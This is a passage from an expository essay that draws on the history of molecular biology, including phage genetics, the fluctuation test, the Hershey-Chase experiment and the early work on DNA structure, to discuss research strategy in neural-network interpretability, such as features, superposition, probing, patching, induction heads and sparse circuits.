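# What the history of molecular biology suggests about research strategy in AI interpretability

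## What a mechanism is, in a cell and in a neural network

Molecular biology is the study of the large molecules in living things, chiefly DNA, RNA and proteins, and the processes they take part in. It grew out of a question about heredity. Geneticists in the 1930s knew a good deal about how traits pass from parents to offspring but very little about what a gene physically is. Between about 1940 and 1966, geneticists, physicists and chemists found out how cells copy genes and use them to make proteins. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Biology* (2005), Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation introduced the field's name in a 1938 report. Francis Crick, one of its central figures, said he adopted the name because he was tired of telling clergymen that he was a mixture of crystallographer, biophysicist, biochemist and geneticist.

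Interpretability, a much younger field, is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and image classifiers. Nobody writes the rules such a program follows. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good, and nobody knows quite how the result works. Researchers in "mechanistic" interpretability look for the mechanisms that produce the network's behaviour, and some of them have taken biology as their model. If the comparison is sound, the history of molecular biology might offer advice about what to study first, when to theorise and when to experiment, and how to notice a wrong assumption. Whether that advice carries over depends in part on whether researchers in the two fields are looking for the same kind of thing.

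### Entities, activities and gaps

Philosophers of science use the word "mechanism" for more than machinery such as gears and levers. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Entities are things such as molecules, membranes and nerve cells. Activities are what the entities do, such as binding, unwinding, repelling or diffusing. Organisation includes the position and orientation of the entities and the order and speed of the activities. The changes are regular in that the mechanism works the same way, always or for the most part, under the same conditions.

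Unlike earlier accounts, which described parts that interact according to laws, this definition requires activities. Machamer and colleagues argue that biologists seldom have a law to cite (none describes how proteins bind to regions of DNA), and that a list of parts and their successive states leaves out how one state brings about the next. If a mechanism is drawn as A → B → C, the arrows represent the activities that explain how each stage produces the next. If nobody can name the activity an arrow represents, the description is incomplete.

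Whether a description of a mechanism is complete depends on the field, because each field stops at some level of detail. Molecular biologists normally stop at molecules, ions and the bonds between them, though they might one day need quantum mechanics for some problem. Machamer and colleagues call this "bottoming out". They also distinguish a mechanism schema, an abstract outline whose roles can be filled with known parts, from a mechanism sketch, which still contains black boxes. "DNA → RNA → protein" is now a schema. Darden (2002) recounts in *Strategies for Discovering Mechanisms* that it was a sketch when James Watson first drew something like it in 1952, because the stage involving RNA was still unknown.

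### One gene, from DNA to protein

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and cells build proteins from twenty standard kinds. The order of the amino acids largely determines how the chain folds and so what the protein can do. DNA consists of two chains wound round each other in a helix, and each unit of a chain carries one of four bases: adenine (A), thymine (T), cytosine (C) or guanine (G). Bases on opposite chains pair up, A with T and C with G, so the sequence of either chain determines the sequence of the other. Hydrogen bonds, which are weak attractions between slightly charged parts of the bases, hold the pairs together.

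An invented gene, far shorter than a typical real one, could have the eighteen bases ATG CAC TTT GGC AAA TAA. The spaces are for readability and correspond to nothing in the molecule. The opposite strand, position by position, is TAC GTG AAA CCG TTT ATT.

The cell first copies the gene into RNA, a close relative of DNA in which uracil (U) replaces thymine (T). An enzyme opens the helix and builds an RNA chain against the opposite strand, one base pair at a time. The resulting chain, AUG CAC UUU GGC AAA UAA, is the original gene with U in place of T. Biologists call this copy messenger RNA and the copying transcription.

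The messenger then attaches to a ribosome, the particle on which the cell assembles proteins. The ribosome moves along it three bases at a time, and each group of three, called a codon, specifies one amino acid or a stop. Amino acids do not themselves pair with bases, so the cell uses transfer RNA, a small RNA molecule with three exposed bases at one end and an amino acid at the other. The transfer RNA for CAC has the bases GUG and carries histidine, which an enzyme uses energy to load onto it beforehand. This loading ties the codon to the amino acid, so histidine need not resemble CAC or touch it. At the ribosome, GUG pairs with CAC, the ribosome joins the histidine to the growing chain, and the next codon moves into place.

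| Gene | Opposite strand | Messenger RNA | Transfer RNA | Amino acid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATG | TAC | AUG | UAC | methionine (also the start signal) |
| CAC | GTG | CAC | GUG | histidine |
| TTT | AAA | UUU | AAA | phenylalanine |
| GGC | CCG | GGC | CCG | glycine |
| AAA | TTT | AAA | UUU | lysine |
| TAA | ATT | UAA | none | stop |

When the ribosome reaches the stop codon UAA, it releases a chain of five amino acids. A codon has three bases, and each can be one of four, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 codons. That is more than twenty amino acids and a stop signal require, and most amino acids have several codons. CAC and CAU, for example, both specify histidine. Someone who knows the mechanism can predict what an intervention will do. Changing the sixth base of the gene from C to A changes the second codon from CAC to CAA, and the second amino acid from histidine to glutamine.

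Competent people in the early 1950s pictured protein synthesis quite differently. A diagram that the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew in 1953 included the energy supply and the place of assembly, but no step that could put the amino acids in order. Watson's 1954 picture had one. Adapting an idea from the physicist George Gamow, he supposed that the bases of RNA formed holes of different shapes and that each amino acid dropped into the hole it fitted. As Machamer and colleagues point out, this scheme made protein synthesis intelligible. It named entities, an activity (fitting) and a product, and it agreed with the evidence that RNA was involved. But it was wrong, because the ordering is done by hydrogen bonding between messenger and transfer RNA. Any field that aims to produce understanding should therefore remember that an explanation can be false even when it has no gaps.

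The modern account does not cover every case. In some viruses the sequence is RNA → protein, and in retroviruses it is RNA → DNA → RNA → protein. In the late 1970s biologists also found that many genes have coding stretches separated by stretches that do not code for protein, and that cells can splice the coding stretches together in more than one way.

### What is inside a network

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes on the sum, often after replacing a negative sum with zero. The number it passes on is called its activation. With inputs 2 and 3 and weights 1.5 and −0.5, the activation is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. The weights stay the same after training, while the activations change with every image or sentence. A researcher with access to the network can read every weight and activation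 exactly.

The description of a network is complete at the level of arithmetic, where every step is a multiplication, an addition or some other simple operation. But it explains almost nothing, much as a record of every atom in a bacterium would not explain how the bacterium makes protein. Biologists in 1950 still had to discover both the parts and the activities, whereas interpretability researchers start with the lowest-level ones and lack the larger entities that would make the whole intelligible.

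Their usual candidate is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents internally. The standard early examples come from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which studied an image classifier named InceptionV1 and found neurons that respond to curves at particular orientations and others that respond to wheels or to dogs' heads. Weights connect features into circuits, sets of parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars. Its weights are arranged so that window detectors excite it when they fire towards the top of its field of view, and wheel detectors excite it when they fire towards the bottom. This looks very much like a mechanism in the philosophers' sense, with entities (the detectors), activities (exciting and inhibiting) and an organisation in which position matters.

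Other neurons respond to several unrelated things. One in the same network responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues call such neurons polysemantic and regard them as a serious obstacle to understanding circuits. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections between meanings.

One way around the obstacle is to treat a feature as a direction, meaning a particular mixture of neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons whose activations may be negative, and the network represents "car" by the direction (0.8, 0.6) and "dog" by the direction (−0.6, 0.8). A picture of a car, at strength 5, produces the activations 5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4, 3). A picture of a dog at the same strength produces (−3, 4). The second neuron is active for both, so it would look polysemantic on its own. Multiplying each activation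 by the corresponding number in the car direction and adding the results gives the strength of "car". This is 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 = 5 for the car picture and 0.8 × (−3) + 0.6 × 4 = 0 for the dog picture. A picture with both a car and a dog produces the sum (1, 7), and measuring each feature along its own direction still gives 5.

This works because the two directions are perpendicular, and two neurons allow only two perpendicular directions. A third feature, "bridge", could lie along (0, 1). At strength 5 it gives (0, 5), which measures 5 for bridge but also 3 for car and 4 for dog. The network can still identify which feature is present if the three seldom occur together. This interference is much milder with thousands of neurons, because a space of many dimensions has room for an enormous number of almost perpendicular directions. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks use such directions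 to store more features than they have neurons, spreading each feature over many neurons. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues saw the car detector's signal pass into several neurons in the next layer that mostly detected dogs.

Because of superposition, many researchers looked for units other than neurons, in particular by using sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that rewrite activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. How unsuitable individual neurons are as units of analysis is now an open question again. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in language models gave as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders did, and they built a method for tracing circuits directly on neurons.

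### What researchers can do to a network

Four operations recur throughout the field, and the two-neuron layer is enough to show each.

Probing means training a simple classifier to predict some property of the input from the activations. Given enough labelled pictures, a probe for cars would learn a direction close to (0.8, 0.6). This would show that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it, since later layers might ignore that direction.

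Ablation removes part of the network's activity. Subtracting the car component (4, 3) from the activations (1, 7) of a picture with a dog and a car leaves (−3, 4), the activations for the dog alone. If the network then fails to mention the car, the direction of that component affected its output. Steering adds a component instead. Researchers add (4, 3) to the activations for a dog picture and check whether the network behaves as though a car were there.

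Patching replaces some of a network's activations with activations from another input. Given "The capital of France is", a language model will continue with "Paris". A researcher can run the same sentence with "Italy", record the activations at one place in the network, and insert them at the same place during the run on France. If the answer changes to "Rome", the activations there carry information about which country the sentence names. Repeating this at other places lets the researcher follow that information through the layers. An advantage of patching over crude removal is that the network does produce the inserted values, at least for some input.

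Biologists reason in a similar way about genes. A mutation that disables a gene shows that the gene is necessary for some activity of the cell, while one that makes the gene over-active gives a different kind of evidence, much as steering does in a neural network. In both fields the intervention tests a claim about what a part does, so someone must first have made the claim. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) accordingly treats forming a hypothesis about a component and validating it as separate tasks.

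It is harder to decide which parts to make claims about. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe that researchers use "feature" for both an internal component (a neuron or direction) and the property of the input that it stands for (a curve, the Golden Gate Bridge). They also doubt that a network has a single correct division into parts. Sparse autoencoders yield coarser or finer features depending on the experimenter's settings, which many researchers take as a sign that the true features haven't been found yet. Williams and colleagues reply that biology has no privileged level either. Ecologists and biochemists both describe mechanisms, at different levels, and which level matters depends on what one wants to explain or control.

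The reply is fair for accounts at different levels, but less reassuring about rival accounts at the same level. Whether RNA orders amino acids by the shape of its holes or by base pairing never depended on anyone's explanatory purposes, and biologists made progress by treating it as a question with one answer. Williams and colleagues allow for this, since they aim partly to help researchers tell real obstacles from artefacts of a chosen scheme, but nobody has a general method for doing so.

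### Where the comparison came from

*Zoom In*, which Chris Olah and five colleagues at OpenAI published in March 2020, made an early and explicit comparison with biology. They argued that the microscope had led to cell biology, a new kind of inquiry rather than just a more careful zoology, and that close study of single neurons and weights might lead to a similar change in the study of neural networks. They made three claims: that features are the basic units of networks and correspond to directions, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They modeled these on three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Schwann's third claim, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues chose him partly for that reason, because they thought it useful to state a strong claim plainly even if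 it might turn out false.

Olah and colleagues had much stronger evidence for some of their three claims than for others. They had seven lines of evidence for the curve detectors. For example, images optimised to excite a detector contained curves, and so did the photographs that excited it most. As such a photograph was rotated, the detector gradually stopped firing and the detector for the next orientation started. They also set the weights of a replacement detector by hand, following their account of the circuit, and it behaved much like the original. They conceded that the detectors might still respond to something else in rare cases. They had only "anecdotal" evidence that features recur across networks, from a few low-level features in a handful of vision models. This claim matters because it affects how much researchers can learn about other networks by studying one. Biologists could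 learn about life in general from a bacterium because organisms share so much of their molecular machinery. If networks do not share features in this way, Olah and colleagues wrote, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these stop changing every year.

The essay also proposed a standard of evidence. Interpretability in 2020 had no agreed objects of study, methods or ways of judging results. Some researchers wanted benchmarks and others wanted studies with human users. Olah and colleagues suggested treating interpretability as a natural science, in which researchers make empirical claims about a particular network and try to refute them. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when the weights change, just as someone who knows the genetic code can predict the effect of a changed base. However, such claims cover only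 tiny pieces of a network. Olah and colleagues hoped that claims about the behaviour of a whole model would break down into claims about circuits, but they had not shown this.

Olah (2021), in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, listed parallels between the two fields. Interpretability researchers resemble early anatomists at their first dissections. A polysemantic neuron resembles a gene with several unrelated effects. The same feature arising in separate networks resembles convergent evolution, as when bats and dolphins each evolved echolocation. Olah called the note speculative and non-rigorous, said he was a layman in biology, and warned that he might not stand by it on further thought. He also noted that interpretability researchers have an advantage over neuroscientists because they can access all of a network's weights.

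Nearly all of Olah's parallels are between something in an organism and something in a network. They cover little of how biologists worked, and those methods could be useful even if the parallels fail. For example, it could still be good policy to begin with the simplest system that shows the phenomenon, even if neurons turn out to be nothing like genes. Philosophers have come closer to discussing method. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, urge AI researchers to adopt the coordinated discovery strategies of the life sciences, and *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) includes causal-mechanistic and falsifiable explanation in its definition of the field.

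It is hard to know which of the molecular biologists' habits could help people who look for mechanisms in neural networks. Histories of science dwell on the people who succeeded, and a habit that worked in 1953 may have been sound policy or luck. It helps to ask what about cells, or about the state of knowledge at the time, made the habit work, and whether the same holds for networks. It also helps to look at cases where interpretability researchers have already worked the same way, and at how far it got them.

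## Bacteriophage: choosing the simplest system to study

Max Delbrück, a German physicist, came to the California Institute of Technology in 1937 to learn genetics. Geneticists there worked on the fruit fly *Drosophila*. In a 1978 interview with Caltech, Delbrück recalled that he could not understand their papers, in which every genotype was "about a mile long". Then he heard about Emory Ellis, a physical chemist on a cancer fellowship, who was growing bacteriophage.

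A bacteriophage, or phage, is a virus that infects bacteria. Ellis had isolated one from a litre of Los Angeles sewage. When he put phage particles on a plate covered with bacteria, each particle infected a cell, its offspring infected the neighbouring cells, and by the next morning they had left a clear hole about a millimetre wide, called a plaque. Anyone could count the plaques by eye and know how many particles had been there. Delbrück saw this as a way to do simple experiments on "something like atoms in biology", so he gave up *Drosophila* and joined Ellis.

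Phage had other advantages for studying how genes reproduce. A memoir of Delbrück from the National Academy of Sciences (2024) describes the particles as roughly half protein and half nucleic acid (the family of molecules that includes DNA and RNA). About 30 minutes after a single particle infects a bacterium, the cell bursts and releases a hundred or more new particles. The geneticist Hermann Muller had suggested in 1922 that phage was the simplest model of the gene, but few people had pursued the idea.

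Alfred Hershey, a bacteriologist in St Louis, had learned to handle phage while studying immune reactions. According to Stahl (2001), in *Alfred Day Hershey*, phage appealed to him as a subject for genetics because researchers could handle enormous numbers of particles and so find rare mutants. The number of plaques was also proportional to the volume of liquid tested, so they could measure mutation rates far more exactly than in most other viruses. Hershey studied mutations that affect how quickly phage bursts its host and others that affect which bacteria it can infect. When two strains grew in the same cell, some of the offspring combined the mutations of both. Delbrück independently found the same thing. Researchers could therefore study phage genetics by crossing strains, as they did with flies and peas, but get results in a day.

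### Seven strains and a summer course

Delbrück met Salvador Luria, an Italian biologist, at the end of 1940. *Delbruck*, an article in Caltech's magazine *Engineering and Science*, says they set aside the previous 25 years of phage results and began again. One problem with the older work was that laboratories used different phages, so nobody could tell whether two results disagreed or concerned different viruses. In 1944 Delbrück declared what biologists now call the "phage treaty", under which the group concentrated on seven strains, T1 to T7, that all infect the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. *Temporal Stability and Genetic Diversity of 48-Year-Old T-Series Phages* points out that the shared strains let researchers compare results between laboratories.

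Luria thought that phage research would remain unimportant unless more people joined it, and in 1945 he and Delbrück started a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island. Applicants had to pass a test on multiplying and dividing large numbers, because Delbrück had once tried to teach undergraduates who couldn't. Few of the students took up phage research, but Delbrück still thought the course useful because it produced people who could read the phage literature. Attendance at the phage group's annual meetings grew from eight people in 1947 to hundreds by 1969.

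Concentrating on so few strains had drawbacks, but most of them appeared much later. *Completing the BASEL phage collection to unlock hidden diversity* describes the narrow range of well-studied phages as a severe limitation for researchers who now want to use phages in medicine. In 1944, more diversity would mostly have made the group's question harder to answer.

### The fluctuation test

When phage attacks a culture of bacteria, nearly all the bacteria die and the liquid clears. Some hours later it often turns cloudy again with bacteria that resist the phage and pass this resistance to their descendants. *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance* (Luria and Delbrück, 1943) compared two explanations. The acquired immunity hypothesis is that every bacterium has the same small chance of surviving an attack, and that survival makes it and its descendants immune. The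 mutation hypothesis is that a bacterium occasionally becomes resistant by chance while the culture is growing, before any phage is present, and passes the resistance on.

A direct test was impossible, because the only way to identify a resistant bacterium was to expose it to phage. Luria first tried to measure whether the proportion of resistant bacteria rose as a culture grew, as the mutation hypothesis predicts, but the numbers varied so much from day to day that they seemed useless. According to Robert Robbins's introduction to a 2001 edition of Luria and Delbrück's paper, Luria found the answer at a faculty dance in February 1943. He was teasing a colleague about his losses at a slot machine when the colleague hit the jackpot. Luria realized that mutation would produce jackpots too, and that the variation he had been trying to get rid of could show whether resistance arose by mutation.

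Suppose an experimenter grows many separate cultures, each from a few bacteria, and later adds phage to all of them. If immunity is acquired, the survivors in each culture are a random sample of a huge population, so the number of survivors per culture should follow a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for rare and independent events. In a Poisson distribution, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean.

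If resistance comes from mutation, the final number of resistant bacteria depends on when the mutations happen. A bacterium that mutates ten generations before the end leaves 2¹⁰ = 1,024 resistant descendants, while one that mutates at the very end counts only once. The earlier mutations are also 1,024 times rarer, because there were 1,024 times fewer bacteria that could mutate. Every generation therefore contributes equally to the mean, but earlier generations contribute more to the variance. Making each family 1,024 times larger multiplies the variance by 1,024², while the rarity of such families divides it by only 1,024. The earliest mutations therefore dominate the variance, which should be much larger than the mean.

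Robbins gives an example with 64 bacteria, of which 12 are resistant and belong to two families of eight and four. If he divides the 64 bacteria at random into eight groups, the mean is 1.5 resistant bacteria per group, and the variance in his samples is between 1.25 and 1.75. If he instead groups them by descent, the counts are 0, 8, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0 and 0, so the mean is still 1.5 but the variance is 7.75.

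Luria first checked that his counting method did not itself produce large variations. He took repeated samples from a single culture, where both hypotheses predict a variance close to the mean, and then compared them with samples from separate cultures.

| What Luria compared | Number of counts | Mean resistant colonies | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples from one culture | 10 | 16.7 | 15 |
| Samples from another single culture | 10 | 51.4 | 27 |
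| Separate cultures | 9 | 26.8 | 1,217 |
| Separate cultures | 12 | 30 | 6,620 |
| Separate cultures | 87 | 28.6 | 6,431 |

In the series of 87 cultures, 29 had no resistant bacteria, 17 had one, and four (Luria's jackpots) had more than 200 each.

The 29 empty cultures also gave an estimate of the mutation rate. Resistant bacteria come in families, but the mutations that start the families happen independently, so the number of mutations per culture does follow a Poisson distribution. If the average is m, the share of cultures with no mutation is

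P₀ = e⁻ᵐ.

Here P₀ = 29/87 = 0.33, so m = ln 3 = 1.10 mutations per culture. Each culture had grown to about 240 million bacteria. Dividing 1.10 by that number gives the mutation rate per bacterium over the time a culture takes to grow by a factor of e. Multiplying by ln 2 gives the rate per doubling time, which is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁹, or roughly one mutation per 300 million bacteria in each division cycle. Measuring this rate did not require seeing a mutation happen or knowing what a gene was made of.

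The data did not fit the mutation theory perfectly. Luria and Delbrück's second method, based on the average number of resistant bacteria, gave a mutation rate about five times higher than the first for the same 87 cultures. The variation between cultures was also greater than their theory predicted in nearly every experiment. They attributed both discrepancies to an excess of large families from early mutations, perhaps because actively growing bacteria mutate more often. But the acquired-immunity hypothesis fit the data much worse, since in one series the variance was more than 600 times the mean.

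Robbins calls the test the first real proof that bacteria have genes and that the genes mutate. Luria and Delbrück claimed less, writing that the resemblance between the changes to resistance and mutations in higher organisms might be merely formal. They had established that the survivors occurred in groups of related bacteria, but their statistics could not show whether a resistant bacterium interacted with the phage before surviving it.

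### What genes are made of

Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty at the Rockefeller Institute had meanwhile approached the gene through chemistry. They worked on pneumococcus, a bacterium that has a harmless "rough" form and a virulent "smooth" form with a coat of complex sugar. An extract of smooth bacteria could turn rough ones smooth, and their descendants stayed smooth. Delbrück remembered that people had supposed the sugar itself caused the change by seeding more sugar, as a crystal seeds more crystal in a saturated solution. After nearly a decade of purification, Avery and his colleagues reported in 1944 that the active substance was DNA. Enzymes that break down DNA destroyed its activity, while enzymes that break down protein or RNA did not.

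Few people had expected this. *A Speculative History of DNA* (Cobb, 2016) recounts that biologists thought of DNA as a dull molecule with its four bases in equal proportions, which could hardly account for the variety of genes, while proteins were known to vary enormously. Wendell Stanley had also mistakenly reported in 1936 that the active part of a plant virus was protein, and he later shared a Nobel Prize for this work. Avery's result quickly persuaded some researchers, but his Rockefeller colleague Alfred Mirsky argued that a trace of protein left in the DNA might have caused it. Further purification could reduce the trace but could not easily prove that none remained.

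The phage group used a different kind of test, which relied on the fact that protein contains sulfur but almost no phosphorus, while DNA contains phosphorus but no sulfur. Hershey and Chase (1952), in *Independent Functions of Viral Protein and Nucleic Acid in Growth of Bacteriophage*, grew phage T2 with radioactive sulfur or radioactive phosphorus, let it infect bacteria, and shook the infected cells in a kitchen blender to tear off whatever was still attached to the outside. This removed 75 per cent of the sulfur but only 15 per cent of the phosphorus. The cells still produced new phage, which contained less than 1 per cent of the parents' sulfur and at least 30 per cent of their phosphorus.

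The separation was much less clean than textbooks suggest. A quarter of the sulfur stayed with the cells, and protein that got inside could have directed the growth of new phage particles without becoming part of them. Hershey and Chase also did not determine whether any material containing neither sulfur nor DNA entered the cell. They concluded that the protein probably had no function in the growth of phage inside the cell and that the DNA had some function, and they cautioned against drawing further chemical inferences from their experiments. By 1955 Hershey's laboratory had found that some protein enters with the DNA.

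Hershey himself remained doubtful. Cobb (2013) quotes his talk at Cold Spring Harbor in June 1953, weeks after Watson and Crick published the double helix. He said that biologists were about equally divided, and guessed that DNA would not prove to be "a unique determiner of genetic specificity". Three years later he described the evidence as "straightforward but inconclusive" and said that its main value was practical, because chemical results had begun to determine which genetic experiments people did.

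According to the National Library of Medicine's *After the Discovery*, many biologists nevertheless took the blender experiment as the final confirmation, though it was less carefully conceived and executed than Avery's. To explain why the rougher result convinced more people, Stahl points out that Avery had transferred one property of a bacterium's coat, whereas Hershey and Chase made it reasonable to think that DNA carried all of an organism's hereditary information. The order of events also mattered. In 1950 and 1951, members of the phage group had been wondering whether phage worked like a syringe that injected a DNA transforming principle, an idea they took from Avery. Cobb argues that data as rough as Hershey and Chase's would not have convinced anyone without Avery's finding. On that view, it is misleading to ask which experiment proved the point, because each made up for a weakness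 in the other. A contaminant in a pneumococcus extract and leftover protein in a blender are unlikely to produce the same wrong answer.

### The paradox that Delbrück never found

Delbrück was drawn to biology by a lecture the physicist Niels Bohr gave in Copenhagen in 1932, "Light and Life", rather than by the question of what genes are made of. Physicists had recently accepted that no single picture describes everything about an atom, because an experiment that reveals one aspect rules out the experiment that would reveal another. Bohr called this complementarity and suggested that something similar might hold for living things. Perhaps one could not observe an organism as a living animal and track it as a collection of molecules at the same time. Delbrück found the idea vague and annoying but also fascinating, and he took a job in Berlin partly to be near its biology institutes.

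Accounts differ on what Delbrück hoped to find. Engineering and Science describes him as expecting radical new principles comparable to quantum mechanics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy emphasises that he resisted reducing biology to physics and wanted to know what made it distinctive. Either way, phage was a sensible place to look. Physicists had found their paradoxes by studying very simple systems until the old explanations failed, and a paradox about reproduction should be easiest to recognise in a system that does little else. No such paradox appeared, and ordinary chemistry was enough to explain how genes are copied and used.

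The harm done by the hope is harder to judge. Delbrück read Avery's account of the DNA result in 1943, in a letter from Avery to his brother, but the phage group did not publish its blender experiment until nine years later. Colleagues thought Delbrück hostile to chemistry, and someone who expects chemical explanations to fail has less reason to learn chemistry. In 1978 he gave a different reason, which was that biochemists could go on tracing how a cell converts one small molecule into another without ever finding out how a gene makes another gene. This was a fair complaint about the biochemistry of the 1940s, but the more abstract phage research he favoured eventually stopped being productive too. Stahl reports that a 1958 paper by Hershey, which extended a mathematical analysis of phage crosses by Delbrück and Nicolo Visconti, convinced many readers and Hershey himself that this was not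 a productive way to understand reproduction. Hershey had more success studying the chemistry and structure of phage DNA.

The benefits are easier to trace. The hope brought Delbrück into biology, and others after him. In 1944 the physicist Erwin Schrödinger published *What Is Life?*, a short book that presented Delbrück's early model of the gene, and several physicists who read it moved into phage research. Delbrück was later glad that Bohr, who was usually too cautious to be definitely wrong, had this time made a prediction clear enough to be disproved. The mistaken idea did little damage because the experiments it inspired did not depend on it. The fluctuation test, for example, did not rely on complementarity.

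### Small networks chosen on purpose

Interpretability researchers have also looked for simple systems. In 2021 Nelson Elhage, Neel Nanda, Olah and others at the AI company Anthropic published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers, when the large models of the time had around a hundred. They also left out the layers of ordinary neurons and kept only the parts called attention heads.

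Attention heads move information from one token to another. The network keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds to these lists. A head computes a "query" from the current token's list and a "key" from each earlier token's list. When a key matches the query well, the head copies information from that key's token to the current one.

Suppose the text is "Captain Orlov opened the door. Captain", and each word is one token. A two-layer model can predict "Orlov" in the following way:

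1. A head in the first layer copies information from each token to the one after it. The list for "Orlov" now also records that the preceding token was "Captain".
2. At the second "Captain", a head in the second layer computes a query that matches any token preceded by "Captain". The key for "Orlov" contains that record, so the two match.
3. The same head copies the identity of "Orlov" to the current position and raises the probability that "Orlov" comes next.

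The second-layer head is an induction head. It needs the first layer because the token "Orlov" alone contains no information about what came before it. The mechanism continues repeated sequences even when the tokens are random, so it does not depend on the name having appeared in training. Elhage and colleagues could follow each step in the weights, so the mechanism had, in the vocabulary of Machamer and colleagues, no missing activities between its stages. Researchers later found heads that behave the same way in much larger models, although whether an explanation carries over from a simple system to a complex one is a separate question.

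In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which nearly all the weights had to be zero, instead of using a small version of an ordinary transformer. Each neuron therefore had only a few connections. The models learned to predict Python code, and the researchers gave them simple tasks such as closing a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without ruining its performance. The remaining circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

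The circuit for quotation marks is simple enough to describe in full. One neuron becomes active at any quotation mark, and another distinguishes double marks from single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model predicts. When the researchers removed only these few parts, the model could no longer do the task.

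Gao and colleagues gave up efficiency, since a weight-sparse model needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability. Larger sparse models offered a better trade-off between ability and clarity, but the researchers could not yet keep the circuits understandable beyond some tens of millions of non-zero weights. They also tried to explain an ordinary model by linking it to a sparse one, but described those results as preliminary.

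### What made phage a good choice

Besides being small, phage was quick and cheap to work with, and small networks are even quicker and cheaper. A two-layer transformer takes little time to train, and anyone can then copy it exactly and repeat an experiment on the same copy, which Luria could never do with a culture.

Plaques, however, gave phage researchers a direct way to count what they wanted to explain, because a plaque appeared only where a particle had reproduced. According to *Bacteriophage titering by optical density means*, Gunther Stent, a member of the phage group, wrote in 1963 that the plaque assay had probably done more than anything else to make the field's growth possible. Interpretability researchers mostly lack a comparable count of how much of a network's behaviour they have explained. Gao and colleagues reasonably used circuit size as their measure, but people do not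 always understand a small circuit. Nor have interpretability researchers agreed on anything like the seven T phages, although many have worked on the same few public models.

Phage also reproduced, mutated and passed on its mutations, which was the whole of the phenomenon Delbrück cared about. A two-layer transformer is an excellent choice for studying how models continue a repeated sequence, because it shows the whole of that phenomenon. But it cannot write a working program or carry out a plan, so someone who wants to explain those abilities will have to find another simple system or study a large model directly.

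Finally, phage reproduces using the machinery of the bacterium it infects, so anyone who studied it was already studying part of a cell. A small transformer trained on ordinary text is similarly connected to large models, since it has the same kinds of parts and learns the same task. The connection is weaker for weight-sparse models, because Gao and colleagues changed how the network learns in order to make it easier to understand, and an ordinary network may solve the same problem differently. Delbrück's later career shows how much this connection can matter. In the early 1950s he left phage for *Phycomyces*, a fungus that grows in response to light, which he hoped would be an equally simple system for studying the senses. It attracted a small group of researchers but, having no nerve cells, never did for the study of the senses what phage had done for genetics.

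## The double helix: building models from few facts

James Watson, who had taken his doctorate under Luria, came to Cambridge in 1951 and met Francis Crick, a physicist who had turned to studying proteins. Both thought that the central problem in biology was the chemical structure of the gene. Crick (1979) gave them both credit mainly for choosing that problem and sticking to it. It was far from obvious that the structure of DNA would be informative. DNA fibres scatter X-rays into a pattern of many sharp spots, so the molecule must be very regular, whereas anything that carries hereditary information must be irregular somewhere. A clever person could have concluded that X-ray pictures of DNA would reveal nothing about genes, and Crick thought it fortunate that this argument had not influenced them.

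The chemistry of DNA had seemed to support the same conclusion. The tetranucleotide hypothesis, which the chemist Phoebus Levene developed early in the century, held that DNA's four bases occur in equal amounts. Many chemists supposed that the same group of four repeated along the whole chain, as in ATGC ATGC ATGC, which is too monotonous to carry heredity. Erwin Chargaff at Columbia University measured the bases more accurately in the late 1940s and found that their proportions vary between species. He also found, but could not explain, that in every species the amount of A was close to the amount of T, and the amount of G was close to the amount of C. Human DNA, for example, is about 30 per cent A, 30 per cent T, 20 per cent G and 20 per cent C.

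### Chemistry before photographs

Watson and Crick copied their method from Linus Pauling, a chemist at Caltech, who in 1951 worked out how protein chains coil into a shape called the alpha helix. His rivals in Cambridge, Lawrence Bragg, John Kendrew and Max Perutz, had started from X-ray photographs of keratin, the protein in hair. One spot in these photographs seemed to show that the chain repeated every 5.1 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). In 1950 they compared twenty candidate structures, chose the one that best fit the spot, and discarded one fairly similar to the correct structure. Pauling built his model from the lengths and angles of chemical bonds, which he and Robert Corey had spent ten years checking in small molecules. He published the model even though it did not fit the spot, which turned out to come from helices coiling round each other like the strands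 of a rope.

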